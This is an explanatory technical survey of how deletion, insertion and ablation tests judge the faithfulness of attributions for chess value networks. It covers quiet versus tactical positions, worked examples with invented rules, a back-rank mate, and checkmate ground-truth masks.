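# Faithfulness tests for value-network explanations on quiet and tactical positions

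## Value networks, attributions, and quiet and tactical positions

A value network is a neural network that predicts the result of a game from a position. In chess, it takes the placement of the pieces and details such as whose turn it is, and returns a number, or score, that estimates who will win. The strongest chess engines use such scores and play far better than any human, but the scores come without reasons. An attribution is an attempt to explain a score by assigning each piece or square a number for how much it contributed. Researchers test attributions by removing pieces from the board, putting them back in order of importance, or switching off parts of the network, and recording how the score changes. These tests make good sense when the score builds up piece by piece, but it is less clear that they do when the score depends on moves nobody has played yet.

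### What a value network returns

Chess engines have traditionally scored positions in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so a score of +100 centipawns is an advantage worth one extra pawn. The same change in score can affect the likely result by different amounts. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a post by the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, gives three examples. If a lead grows from zero to one pawn, the weaker side can still hold the game. An increase from one to two pawns mostly decides it, and an increase from ten to eleven changes nothing.

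Leela's networks therefore predict chances. Until July 2019 they gave a single expected score, in which a draw counted as half a win. Since then they have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In the post's sample output these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, and the engine reports the same position as 33 centipawns. Where the engine needs one number, the simplest conversion in Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* is Q = W − L, here 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). This conversion loses information, since a dead draw and a wild game with even chances both score 0. The developers show a championship game that Stockfish, the other leading open-source engine, scored at 0.0 from move 22 onward, while Leela's network put the chance of a draw below 50% up to move 50.

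The choice of scale matters for any explanation of the score. If a side that is eleven pawns up loses a rook, its score in pawns drops by about five, but its chance of winning barely changes. The rook therefore has a large contribution when the score is measured in pawns and almost none when it is measured as a chance of winning.

Leela's network has a second output beside the value head. Its policy head gives a probability to every legal move, whereas the value head rates the position as a whole. Neither output involves trying a move out. That is the job of the search, which plays moves on an internal board and runs the network on the positions that result. Leela's search builds a tree of positions, one visit at a time, and on the way down it always follows the move with the highest value of

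Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The sum is high for moves that have turned out well, and also for moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried. At a new position the search runs the network, passes the value back up the path and starts again. When time is up, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

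The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides. If each player's turn counts as one move, the third move of that line is the first player's second turn.

Attributions for value networks explain the static evaluation, which the network computes in a single pass from the current position alone. A value from a search also accounts for the consequences of the moves the search tried.

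### Quiet and tactical positions

A position is quiet when playing out the captures, checks and threats barely changes its value. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, give an example in which nobody is in check, no fork (one piece attacking two at once) is available, and every capture is an exchange of roughly equal pieces. Adding up the pieces and looking at where they stand gives about the right value for such a position.

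In a tactical position, the value depends on a specific forcing sequence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle with a three-move principal variation. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. A count of the pieces after the second move shows only that White has lost a knight, even though White is winning throughout.

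Many positions fall between quiet and tactical, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Engine programmers usually compare the static evaluation with the result of a short search and call the position quiet if the two nearly agree.

### Two families of evaluation network

NNUE networks are small and fast. The name is a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". The design began in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced its addition to that engine in August 2020. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine updates the first layer's sums instead of recomputing them. This speed matters because Stockfish gets its strength from searching enormous numbers of positions. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 searches over 500 million per second on the best hardware. The network is also shallow.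 Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, examined the one in version 14.1, which has a few simple layers and eight alternative sub-networks, one for each phase of the game.

Because such a search handles tactics, the network doesn't have to, and developers choose its training positions accordingly. For a Stockfish network of December 2022, Xu (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, filtered about half of the existing dataset to remove positions where either of the two best moves was a capture. Two months later, Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230209-0650*, removed positions that probably had only one good move. The training data were therefore mostly, but not entirely, quiet. The model card of *sable chess net*, the network of a small engine, justifies a similar filter on the grounds that tactics, rather than the static evaluation,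 decide the game in the discarded positions.

Tan and Watkinson Medina built an engine for Chinese chess and report that noisy positions stopped training from converging and led the engine to sacrifice pieces needlessly. In their only measured comparison, the trained network beat a hand-written evaluation by around 100 rating points. They don't report a match against a network trained on unfiltered data, so they give no measurement of how much the noisy positions hurt play.

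Leela's networks, by contrast, descend from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. The one that interpretability researchers have studied most closely has about 109 million parameters in 15 transformer layers, and it processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a word. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how it learns. The engine plays games against itself, choosing each move by search. Every position in those games is then used to train the policy head to match the search's visit counts and the value head to predict the game's final result. These include tactical positions, such as those with a hanging queen, and the value head has to predict their outcome in one pass.

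Both heads read from a single shared body, so anything the body computes to choose a move is also available to the value head, though the value head may not use it.

The families overlap more than they used to. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun to use a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 18 drew on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 the Stockfish team rescored all the training positions with a strong Leela network. A small network trained this way can learn a large network's scores without learning how the large network computed them.

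### Attribution and faithfulness

Write f(x) for the network's value in position x. An attribution gives each piece i a number φᵢ, and in many methods the numbers are supposed to add up to the value:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where φ₀ is the value of some baseline, such as an empty board. For Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, a list of this form was simply correct, with concepts in place of pieces. That function was a weighted sum of terms for material, mobility, king safety and so on, and each term's contribution was its value. The Stockfish developers removed it in version 16.1.

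We can't assume that a neural network's evaluation is a weighted sum of separate terms. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of Stockfish's old evaluation terms to NNUE's output on 100,000 positions, and it explained less than half of the variation. Part of that shortfall may come from the choice of terms rather than from adding them up, since the network may not rely on the features those terms measure.

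Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the network used to arrive at its value. A faithful attribution can still be wrong about the position. Suppose a knight can take an undefended rook, but a small network trained on few such positions scores the position as level, based on the pieces' textbook values. An attribution that gives each piece its textbook value is faithful to this network, even though it is badly wrong about the position. An attribution that put all the weight on the knight and the rook would fit the position better, but it would be unfaithful because the network did not arrive at its score that way.

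Tablebases store the exact result of every endgame position with few pieces, and *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque et al., 2021) used them as the ground truth for Leela's play. Such a comparison can show that a network is wrong, but not which pieces it relied on.

Agreement with human experts is another separate standard, as king safety shows. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each term in the hand-written evaluation mattered by averaging its effect over combinations of the others, a measure known as the Shapley value. King safety came to 0.019 for NNUE, against 0.086 for the hand-written evaluation. When they looked through positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, they found that the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically. They conclude that it has its own way of measuring the danger. The low value reflects how little the network depends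 on the hand-written formula, so an expert who rejected the attribution because strong players care more about the king would have been mistaken.

### A list of pieces and a line of play

In a quiet position, a list of contributions can explain the evaluation well. Suppose White is a rook and a pawn ahead and nothing is under attack. On the pawn scale, removing the pawn lowers White's evaluation by about one, removing the rook lowers it by about five, and removing both lowers it by about six. Winning chances level off near certainty, so on that scale the drops don't add up even in a quiet position, and a failure to add up is therefore poor evidence of a tactic.

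The mate on h4, by contrast, needs both the knight and the rook. If White has no other win, removing either piece loses the full value of the win, so the two losses add up to twice what White had to lose. Neither piece has a fixed effect of its own. This is joint dependence, where the value depends on several features together and any division of the credit between them is partly a convention. The black pawn further complicates the division, since its forced capture is a step in the line that beats Black. The squares g6 and h4 also matter because of what will arrive there, but a list that scores only the pieces on the board omits empty squares.

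None of this proves that a list must fail for a given network, because the network may have computed its value without using the mate, even though the mate exists in the position.

### Tactical positions and look-ahead

"Tactical" describes a position, while "uses look-ahead" describes a network that works with representations of later moves within a single pass, with no search running. A network can evaluate a tactical position without using look-ahead, and it can use look-ahead on a position that isn't tactical.

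A network can handle tactics by recognising patterns on the board. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network might learn to play knight forks purely from their geometry. Pálsson and Björnsson found that NNUE, which never learned a policy, could detect forks, mating attacks and promotion chances statically. Their result does not require a shallow network to represent future moves. More recent versions of NNUE need even less inference because their inputs already encode some attacks. sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, added features for pairs in which one piece attacks the square of another. For such a network, the pieces in a fork do act jointly, but the network can compute their joint effect from the current board. If a network fails to detect the fork, ordinary piece values may describe its evaluation well, however tactical the position is.

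A network could in principle look ahead in quiet positions too, by representing the later steps of a slow plan with no capture nearby. Jenner and colleagues did not test for this. They chose hard puzzles because they expected look-ahead to show up there if anywhere, and they say they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

Their evidence also concerns the policy head, and a finding about move choice may not hold for the value. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked a winning move first but the policy head chose another move, although the signs of look-ahead were intact. In 97.0% of those puzzles, the value head, which shares a body with the policy head, scored the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy head's choice. The comparison slightly favors the value head, because it received each position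 one move later, after the hard decision had been made. These figures don't show how much the value head draws on later moves when it scores the starting position.

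## What deletion, insertion and ablation scores measure

If an attribution gives a rook the largest contribution, removing the rook should change the value more than removing a pawn. Deletion and insertion scores apply the same idea to a whole ranking of pieces.

### Procedure and formulas

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores for image classifiers. At the time, researchers often checked whether an attribution highlighted the object a person had outlined in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network might recognise a car partly from the road. An attribution that correctly highlighted the road would then score badly against a human outline of the car, so they designed tests that involve only the network.

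To compute the deletion score, a researcher removes pixels in batches, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and records the probability of the class the network first predicted. The score is the area under this probability curve. If the network relied on the pixels removed first, the probability falls early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so an early rise in probability gives a large area. A good attribution therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

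On a board with n removable pieces, let D(k) be the value after the k top-ranked pieces have come off. Let I(k) be the value when only the k top-ranked pieces stand on an otherwise empty board. The two areas are

deletion score = [½·D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n−1) + ½·D(n)] / n

insertion score = [½·I(0) + I(1) + … + I(n−1) + ½·I(n)] / n

Some researchers use a plain average instead. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, average the outputs after each step and leave out the starting image. When the test removes every piece, this shifts the scores of all rankings for a position by the same amount, so the order of the scores doesn't change. Stopping early matters more, because it tests only the top of the ranking. Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

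Both scores depend only on the order of the features. An attribution that gives a rook 5 and a pawn 1 gets the same score as one that gives them 500 and 1. To judge whether a score is good, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares the curve with that of a random ordering. A chess position has at most 30 removable pieces, while the images in *RISE* have 50,176 pixels, so ranking one piece wrongly can shift the score noticeably.

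Single-feature removal is simpler. It takes one piece off, puts it back, and moves on to the next:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without piece i)

The image version covers one patch at a time. In *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues slid a 64-by-64-pixel window across each image in steps of 8 pixels. The drops Δᵢ are an attribution, so a researcher can rank features by them and compute a deletion score for that ranking. In the paper's tests, ranking by these drops came last of four methods on both scores. On one of the two networks, it had a deletion score of 0.142 and an insertion score of 0.662, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for the winning method, which averages the network's output over thousands of random masks.

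### Adapting the scores to a signed value

What counts as a drop is less obvious for a game value than for a classifier's output, which is the probability of one class. A game value reflects both players' prospects, so some pieces raise it and others lower it.

The closest match to the original procedure is to follow the chances of the player, White or Black, who is more likely to win according to the network's evaluation of the full position. The researcher has to keep following that player even if removing a piece makes the opponent more likely to win. In a level position the players' chances are equal, so the researcher must pick a side or measure the size of the change in either direction. If the network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela's networks do, the researcher can follow the most likely result. If that is a draw, removing a piece from either side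 may lower its probability.

Some outputs rise when the network does worse, so their scores must be read in reverse. *DEX-AR* (2026), which tests attributions for models that process images and text, records perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Removing important regions raises perplexity, so a larger area under the deletion curve indicates a better attribution.

The deletion score also depends on how the ranking treats pieces that count against the chosen player. In an invented example, a level board is worth 0.50 to White, White's rook adds 0.20, White's bishop adds 0.15 and Black's queen takes away 0.30, for a total of 0.55. If the pieces are removed in order of the size of their attributions, the queen goes first, the value rises to 0.85, and the deletion score is 0.675. If they are removed from most helpful to most harmful, the queen goes last and the score is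 0.358, although the attribution is exactly right in both cases. The figure in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* orders features by magnitude, while Yoshikawa and Iwata put the largest positive values first. The order from most helpful to most harmful suits a signed game value because removing helpful pieces makes the value drop.

The last choice is the baseline, the state that counts as "removed". Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because a patch on a blank canvas can add false evidence, such as an oval that may look like a balloon.

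Chess has a more natural baseline, the empty square, because squares are often empty in ordinary play. The rules require both kings, so the emptiest legal board has only the two kings on it. That position is a draw, with an expected score of 0.50, but the network may return a different number, which a careful test would report. The researcher also has to keep the same player to move and cancel any castling right that depended on a removed rook.

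The choice of baseline can determine which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves this for linear models, which add up weighted features. If removal sets a feature to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times its value, and methods that estimate this product get the best deletion score. If removal adds random noise instead, the change depends on the weight alone, and a different set of methods scores best. In each case, the same methods are also optimal for insertion.

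This conflict disappears if the network's input has a 1 for each piece on the board, because the weight times 1 is the weight. But deep networks are not linear. When Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking by deletion score changed with the baseline. The ranking by insertion score changed less, and they attributed this to the unfamiliar images that insertion starts from.

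### Four pieces and three rules

An invented example shows how the scores respond to joint dependence. White has four pieces, a, b, c and d, and the baseline value is 0.50. Three different rules each give a value of 0.85 when all four pieces are on the board.

Under the additive rule, each piece has a fixed effect, and d has none:

value = 0.50 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.05c

The letters a, b and c stand for pieces. Under the joint rule, the value is 0.85 if all three are present and 0.50 otherwise. Under the either-or rule, it is 0.85 if at least one of a and b is present and 0.50 otherwise.

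One attribution ranks the pieces a, b, c, d. Another ranks them a, d, b, c, which puts the useless piece, d, second. Under the additive rule, deleting the pieces in the first order gives the values 0.85, 0.65, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50, with an area of 0.594. The second order gives 0.85, 0.65, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, with an area of 0.631. The higher area correctly marks the second ranking as worse.

| Rule | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
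|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a, b, c, d | 0.594 | 0.756 |
| Additive | a, d, b, c | 0.631 | 0.719 |
| Additive | average of all 24 rankings | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Joint: a, b and c needed | a, b, c, d | 0.544 | 0.631 |
| Joint: a, b and c needed | a, d, b, c | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Joint: a, b and c needed | average of all 24 rankings | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Either-or: a or b suffices | a, b, c, d | 0.631 | 0.806 |
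| Either-or: a or b suffices | a, d, b, c | 0.719 | 0.806 |
| Either-or: a or b suffices | average of all 24 rankings | 0.748 | 0.748 |

Under the joint rule, both rankings get a deletion score of 0.544 because removing piece a destroys the win and later removals cannot lower the value further. Their insertion scores differ because the value rises only when the last of the three necessary pieces is added, which happens at the third step in one ranking and the fourth in the other.

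Written out for n pieces, with a baseline value v and a gain g from the win, the joint rule gives

deletion score = v + g · (r − ½) / n

insertion score = v + g · (n − w + ½) / n

where r is the rank of the highest-placed necessary piece and w is the rank of the lowest-placed one. Deletion therefore depends only on the best-ranked necessary piece, and insertion only on the worst-ranked. Of the 24 possible rankings, 18 get the best deletion score, since any ranking that starts with a, b or c will do. Only 6 get the best insertion score. Under the additive rule, one ranking alone is best on both.

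The either-or rule reverses this. Removing piece a changes nothing while piece b remains, so the deletion score depends on the lower-ranked piece. Adding either piece brings the whole gain, so the insertion score depends on the higher-ranked one. The two rankings now have different deletion scores but the same insertion score, 0.806.

Removing one feature at a time misstates the features' contributions under both rules. Under the joint rule, removing a, b or c causes a drop of 0.35, so the three drops total 1.05, although the gain is 0.35. The Shapley value would split the gain into three equal shares of about 0.117. Under the either-or rule, removing any single feature causes no drop, although a and b between them account for the whole gain.

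Scores from different positions are also hard to compare. The flawed ranking under the joint rule has a lower deletion score (0.544) than the perfect ranking under the additive rule (0.594). If tactical positions had lower deletion scores than quiet ones, that alone would not show that their attributions were more faithful.

### A mate on the back rank

The same pattern occurs on a real board. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's.

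```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . q . . . P P P
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is to move and mates by playing the rook from e1 to e8. The rook attacks along the whole back rank, Black's own pawns on f7, g7 and h7 block the king's escape, and the queen on b2 can neither capture the rook nor block the check. Black is well ahead on material alone, with a queen against a rook.

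If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead of h7, the king can escape to h7, so there is no mate and the result depends on material. The table compares what happens in the two positions with good play. A network's output could differ from those results.

| Change | Pawn on h7 | Pawn on h6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | White mates | Black is ahead |
| Remove White's rook | Black is ahead | Black is ahead |
| Remove any one of Black's pawns | Black is ahead | Black is ahead |
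| Remove Black's queen | White mates | White is ahead |
| Remove any one of White's pawns | White mates | Black is ahead |
| Give Black the move | Black is ahead | Black is ahead |

With the pawn on h7, four pieces are necessary for the mate, and three of them belong to Black. Removing an opponent's pawn normally helps, but here it makes White lose. Removing the queen, the strongest piece on the board, changes nothing. With the pawn on h6, only removing the queen changes who is ahead. An attribution that gives each piece its textbook value would suit the h6 position, but it would be badly misleading about the mate if the network's value reflects that mate.

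Piece removal can help show whether the value reflects the mate. If removing the h7 pawn makes White's value collapse but removing the queen barely changes it, the network is responding to the conditions for the mate. It could produce this result by recognizing the pattern of a boxed-in king and an open file, without look-ahead.

Whose turn it is matters as much as any of the four pieces. If it were Black's turn, Black could push the h-pawn to make an escape square and keep the extra material. A list of pieces can't show this because the pieces are the same whoever is to move, and a deletion test that holds the turn fixed doesn't measure it.

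The board also differs from the four-piece rules in that its value doesn't return to a neutral baseline when the mate disappears. Removing the h7 pawn takes White from winning to losing. Removing the queen next makes White the winner again, now with a rook against two pawns. If the queen is removed first, White is winning after both steps, so removing the queen changes the result only when the mate is already gone.

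Insertion starts from the two kings, and adding White's rook gives White a winning position, because a king and rook can force mate against a bare king. The early rise in value therefore comes from this win rather than from the mate on e8. The value then stays high whether the next pieces added are Black's three pawns, which are necessary for the mate on e8, or White's own pawns, which play no part in it. So for the first four steps, true results can't distinguish a ranking that found all four necessary pieces from one that found only the rook.

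Adding a second White rook on d1 creates an either-or case. White can then mate on d8 or e8, and removing either rook alone still leaves a mate. Single-feature removal would therefore give neither rook any credit.

### What has been proved about joint dependence

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied how far any list of separate contributions must miss when features act together. For a set S of removed features, they define the deletion error as the gap between the actual drop and the drop that the list predicts:

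deletion error(S) = | f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ |, summed over the features i in S

where αᵢ is the contribution listed for feature i. The insertion error makes the same comparison for features added to an empty input. Each total covers every possible set S.

Their simplest function is a product, which equals 1 if all the features are present and 0 otherwise. This is the joint rule without the irrelevant piece. The total deletion error of any list for a product has a lower bound. With three features the bound is 2, which a list can reach, for example, by giving each feature ½. Removing one, two or all three features always lowers the product by 1, while this list predicts drops of ½, 1 and 1½.

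You et al. computed the bound on total error for 2 to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. However, each extra feature doubles the number of sets in the total, while their fitted curve grows by a factor of only about 1.94, so the average error per set does not grow. The result shows that no list gets every deletion right, but not that lists become useless as features are added.

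For insertion, they prove that the list giving every feature zero has a total error of at most 1 on a product. Only the full set of features produces the win, so zero is correct for every other set. An attribution can therefore have a low insertion error without identifying which pieces matter. Under an either-or rule, where any single feature is enough, the first feature inserted brings the whole gain. The insertion and deletion formulas then swap, so the insertion error takes exactly the form that the deletion error has for a product.

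Insertion error also has a nonzero lower bound when the function is a sum of two products that share features, such as two separate mates that both use the same rook. You et al. show that deletion and insertion errors both fall to zero if contributions are given to groups of features and each product has its own group. In the back-rank position, a single entry for the rook and Black's three pawns together would describe the mate better than four separate numbers. The right groups are difficult to find, and their system learns them during training.

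These theorems concern the size of the contributions over all sets of features. The curve-based scores use only the order of the contributions and the n + 1 boards along one path. A list can therefore have an unavoidable deletion error and still get the best possible deletion score, as the ranking a, b, c, d does under the joint rule.

### When the two scores disagree

In the original comparison in *RISE*, deletion and insertion ranked the four methods in the same order on both networks. But Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, tested six attribution methods on three networks, using 5,000 small photographs, and report that methods that did well on one score tended to do badly on the other.

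Nielsen and colleagues departed from the original procedure by recording accuracy instead of probability, replacing pixels with the average color, and stopping after 45% of the image. They attribute their result to the replaced pixels, which were absent from the networks' training data. The four-piece example suggests joint dependence as another possible cause. Its rules give an exact value for every combination of pieces, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain why deletion and insertion differ on whether the two rankings are equally good. The experiment by Nielsen and colleagues doesn't separate these causes, so it isn't evidence of joint dependence in image classifiers.

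The scores are better read as measuring different things. *DEX-AR* describes insertion as a check that the highlighted regions are sufficient for the output, and deletion as a check that removing them damages it. Under the joint rule, *a* alone is necessary but far from sufficient, while under the either-or rule it is sufficient but not necessary.

Tests on language models show a similar split. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that their own attribution method did well when the test removed important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. They also found a flaw in earlier tests that kept each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. These tests kept more of the text for methods with higher average scores, which alone could make those methods look more faithful.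 Ordinary deletion and insertion curves avoid this flaw because every method removes or adds the same number of features at each step, although in chess this counts a queen and a pawn equally.

Researchers sometimes combine the scores by subtracting deletion from insertion. Under the joint rule, this difference is 0.0875 for the ranking a, b, c, d and zero for a, d, b, c, so it distinguishes the two rankings. But the flawed ranking also gets 0.0875 under the additive rule. Readers can't tell from the difference alone whether the attribution was wrong or the rule was joint, so a comparison of quiet and tactical positions should report both scores separately.

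### Attributions optimised for the scores

Several recent methods use training or search to find attributions that score well on these tests. Sorting the contributions makes training difficult, because a tiny change in a contribution usually leaves the order, and therefore the score, unchanged. *Learn to Rank* (2026) replaces sorting with a smooth approximation, so that a network can learn to produce attributions by training directly on the deletion and insertion scores.

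Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also train a network to produce attributions. During training, they pick a random number k, keep only the k top-ranked pixels and measure how much of the original prediction remains. On 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers, their method averaged 0.494 for insertion minus deletion, against 0.422 for the method from *RISE*. Their method ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on the other. On one classifier, its score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466 depending on what replaced the removed pixels, but it stayed ahead of the two other methods in that test.

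Møller and colleagues' analysis includes a condition that matters for tactics. One ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. They call this condition arguably unrealistic for many real models, though their method can run without it. Suppose a pawn adds 0.10 by itself, and two other pieces add 0.35 together but nothing separately. The best single piece to keep is the pawn, but the best pair leaves it out, so no ranking is best at both steps.

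The same paper defines deletion as removing the least important features first. Under that definition, as the paper states, the insertion score equals one minus the deletion score if both use the same baseline. The table for the four pieces shows that this equality doesn't hold for the standard deletion score.

Other methods search for the ranking one region at a time. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes them as choosing regions so that the output recovers after as few as possible. Under the joint rule, all the options for the first two choices are tied, because the value stays at 0.50 whichever pieces are chosen. If the search breaks ties at random, it finds a best ranking only half the time. The paper's proposed method looks for a fixed number of decisive regions as a set. This seems better suited to joint dependence, since a search for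 three pieces could find a, b and c together, but the paper is about images, not games.

Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tune the classifier itself so that standard attribution methods score better on it while its predictions stay accurate. This may be useful for someone building a new system, but if the goal is to explain an existing value network, the better scores apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

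A high score shows that the ranking controls the output along the path of altered inputs that the test used. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested whether it also shows that the attribution reflects the original computation. They optimised attributions directly for insertion and got the highest insertion scores in their comparison. Then they used component ablation, which switches off parts of the network. In a late layer of an image classifier, they switched off the channels that mattered most to the original prediction, one by one, until its probability had fallen by more than half. With those channels still off, they ran the insertion test again and computed

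ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

For the optimised attributions, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82, so roughly four-fifths of the score remained. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the partly restored images produced the right answer through a different path in the network. The same kind of optimisation also made entirely black images yield confident predictions. When Zhang and McMillan stopped the optimisation from pushing the network's internal activations away from their original values, the score depended on the original channels again, but the insertion score was somewhat lower.

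The ratio ρ also has a weakness, because the channels left on may have supported the original prediction too. The procedure stops turning channels off once the probability has dropped far enough, and a network with two routes to the same answer behaves like the either-or rule. A high ρ is therefore stronger evidence when other attributions of the same image have a lower ρ with the same channels off.

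The early rise in the back-rank position is a close parallel, since the rook first wins as an extra piece and only later as part of the mate. A researcher could check for this in a value network by switching off the components that support the full position's high value, then adding the pieces again. If the value still jumped when the rook was added, the jump would probably come more from material than from the mate.

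## Tests in which the right explanation is known

A deletion score can show that the pieces ranked highest affect a network's output, but checking that the ranking is right requires an independent answer. The rules of chess provide one for some questions. For example, checkmate has exact conditions, and a short program can find the pieces that satisfy them. Researchers have also built networks by hand, so they know which features those networks use.

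### Checkmate and its essential pieces

*Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022) uses 30 million positions from human games that were played on Lichess in May 2021 and ended in checkmate. About a third of the positions are checkmates, a third are checks that the player can escape, and a third are not checks.

For each position, Mücke and Pfahler computed a mask, an 8-by-8 grid that highlights certain squares. If the king is not in check, the mask highlights every square the opponent controls, since the king is safe as long as it stands on none of them. For a check, it highlights the squares that legal moves start from or end on, because any legal move rules out checkmate. For a checkmate, it highlights each piece whose removal would end the mate. These can include the attacker, the pieces guarding the king's escape squares, and the king's own pieces if they block its way. They call the masks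 "near ground-truth" because other explanations would be equally valid.

They then trained a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to tell the three classes apart. Its input has a 1 or a 0 for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The network classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions correctly. It identifies the state of the game under the rules, not who is likely to win. The experiment therefore tests attributions on joint dependence, but not on tactics that have yet to be played out.

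Mücke and Pfahler compared eight sets of attributions with the masks. Feature ablation removes one piece at a time, and occlusion removes whatever is inside a sliding window. A saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual position. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but passes only positive signals back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with the activity of one layer, here either the first or the last convolutional layer.

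The table gives correlation distances, which are one minus the correlation between attribution and mask. A distance of 0 means the patterns match perfectly, and 1 means they have no linear relation. The last column gives Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the numbers.

| Method | Checkmate | Check | No check | Checkmate, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.049 | 0.623 | 1.016 | 10.22 |
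| Occlusion | 0.049 | 0.623 | 1.016 | 10.22 |
| Input times gradient | 0.281 | 0.605 | 1.046 | 4.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.301 | 0.577 | 1.047 | 2.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.394 | 0.493 | 0.953 | 29.27 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.400 | not given | 0.912 | 11.70 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 0.410 | not given | not given | 3.01 |
| Saliency map | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.921 | 14.17 |

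Occlusion and ablation have identical results, probably because the sliding window covered one input at a time. Both correlate almost perfectly with the checkmate mask. Mücke and Pfahler nevertheless conclude that Guided Grad-CAM was closest overall and that integrated gradients were closest on checkmates. Their conclusion fits the Euclidean distances, which increase when an attribution uses larger numbers than the mask. If an attribution gives 7 to each of five essential pieces and 0 to every other square, its correlation distance is 0 but its Euclidean distance is 13.4. Correlation is more relevant to deletion tests, which don't depend on the scale of the numbers.

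Some of the differences between methods arise because some methods can't give credit to empty squares. Ablation gives an empty square zero because there is no piece to remove. Input times gradient does the same, as do integrated gradients if the baseline is an empty board. These methods come closest to the checkmate mask, which highlights only occupied squares. On the no-check mask, which includes many empty squares, their distances are slightly above 1, while those of the other methods are slightly below.

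None of the methods came near the no-check mask. Mücke and Pfahler take this as a sign that the network uses other criteria to recognize that a king is not in check.

### Two pawns near the king

In one example, White's king on h3 is in check from a queen on h5. A black pawn on f4 guards g3, and White's own pawn occupies g2. If either pawn were gone, the king could escape. Four gradient-based methods clearly highlighted the king and the queen but gave both pawns low attributions.

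Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the pawns' role is harder to recognize because it requires knowing how both kings and pawns move and looking one move ahead. The queen's attack follows from how a single piece moves.

The network may have ignored these pawns, or the attributions may have missed them. The second is more likely, because across the test checkmates the network's output changed most when an essential piece was removed. Mücke and Pfahler don't show the ablation result for this position, however, so the network may still have ignored the pawns here. A gradient can miss such a pawn because it measures the response to a tiny change in the input. The output may barely respond to that change but still fall sharply when the pawn is removed.

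Sensitivity to the f4 pawn would not show internal look-ahead either, since the pawn already attacks g3 on the current board.

### A mask made by removing pieces

Ablation succeeds on checkmates partly because of how the test is designed. The mask highlights the pieces whose removal ends the mate, and ablation measures how the output changes when a piece is removed. If the network classifies the altered boards correctly, the results have to be similar. The distance of 0.049 is therefore good evidence that the network applies the rules correctly to boards with one piece missing, but only weak evidence that ablation is the best attribution method.

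The mask and ablation also miss the same pieces. If two pieces guard the same escape square, either one is enough, so the mask highlights neither and ablation gives neither any credit. The comparison counts this as a success, although the mate needs at least one of them. If the mask listed every guard of every escape square, the comparison would count ablation's result as an error.

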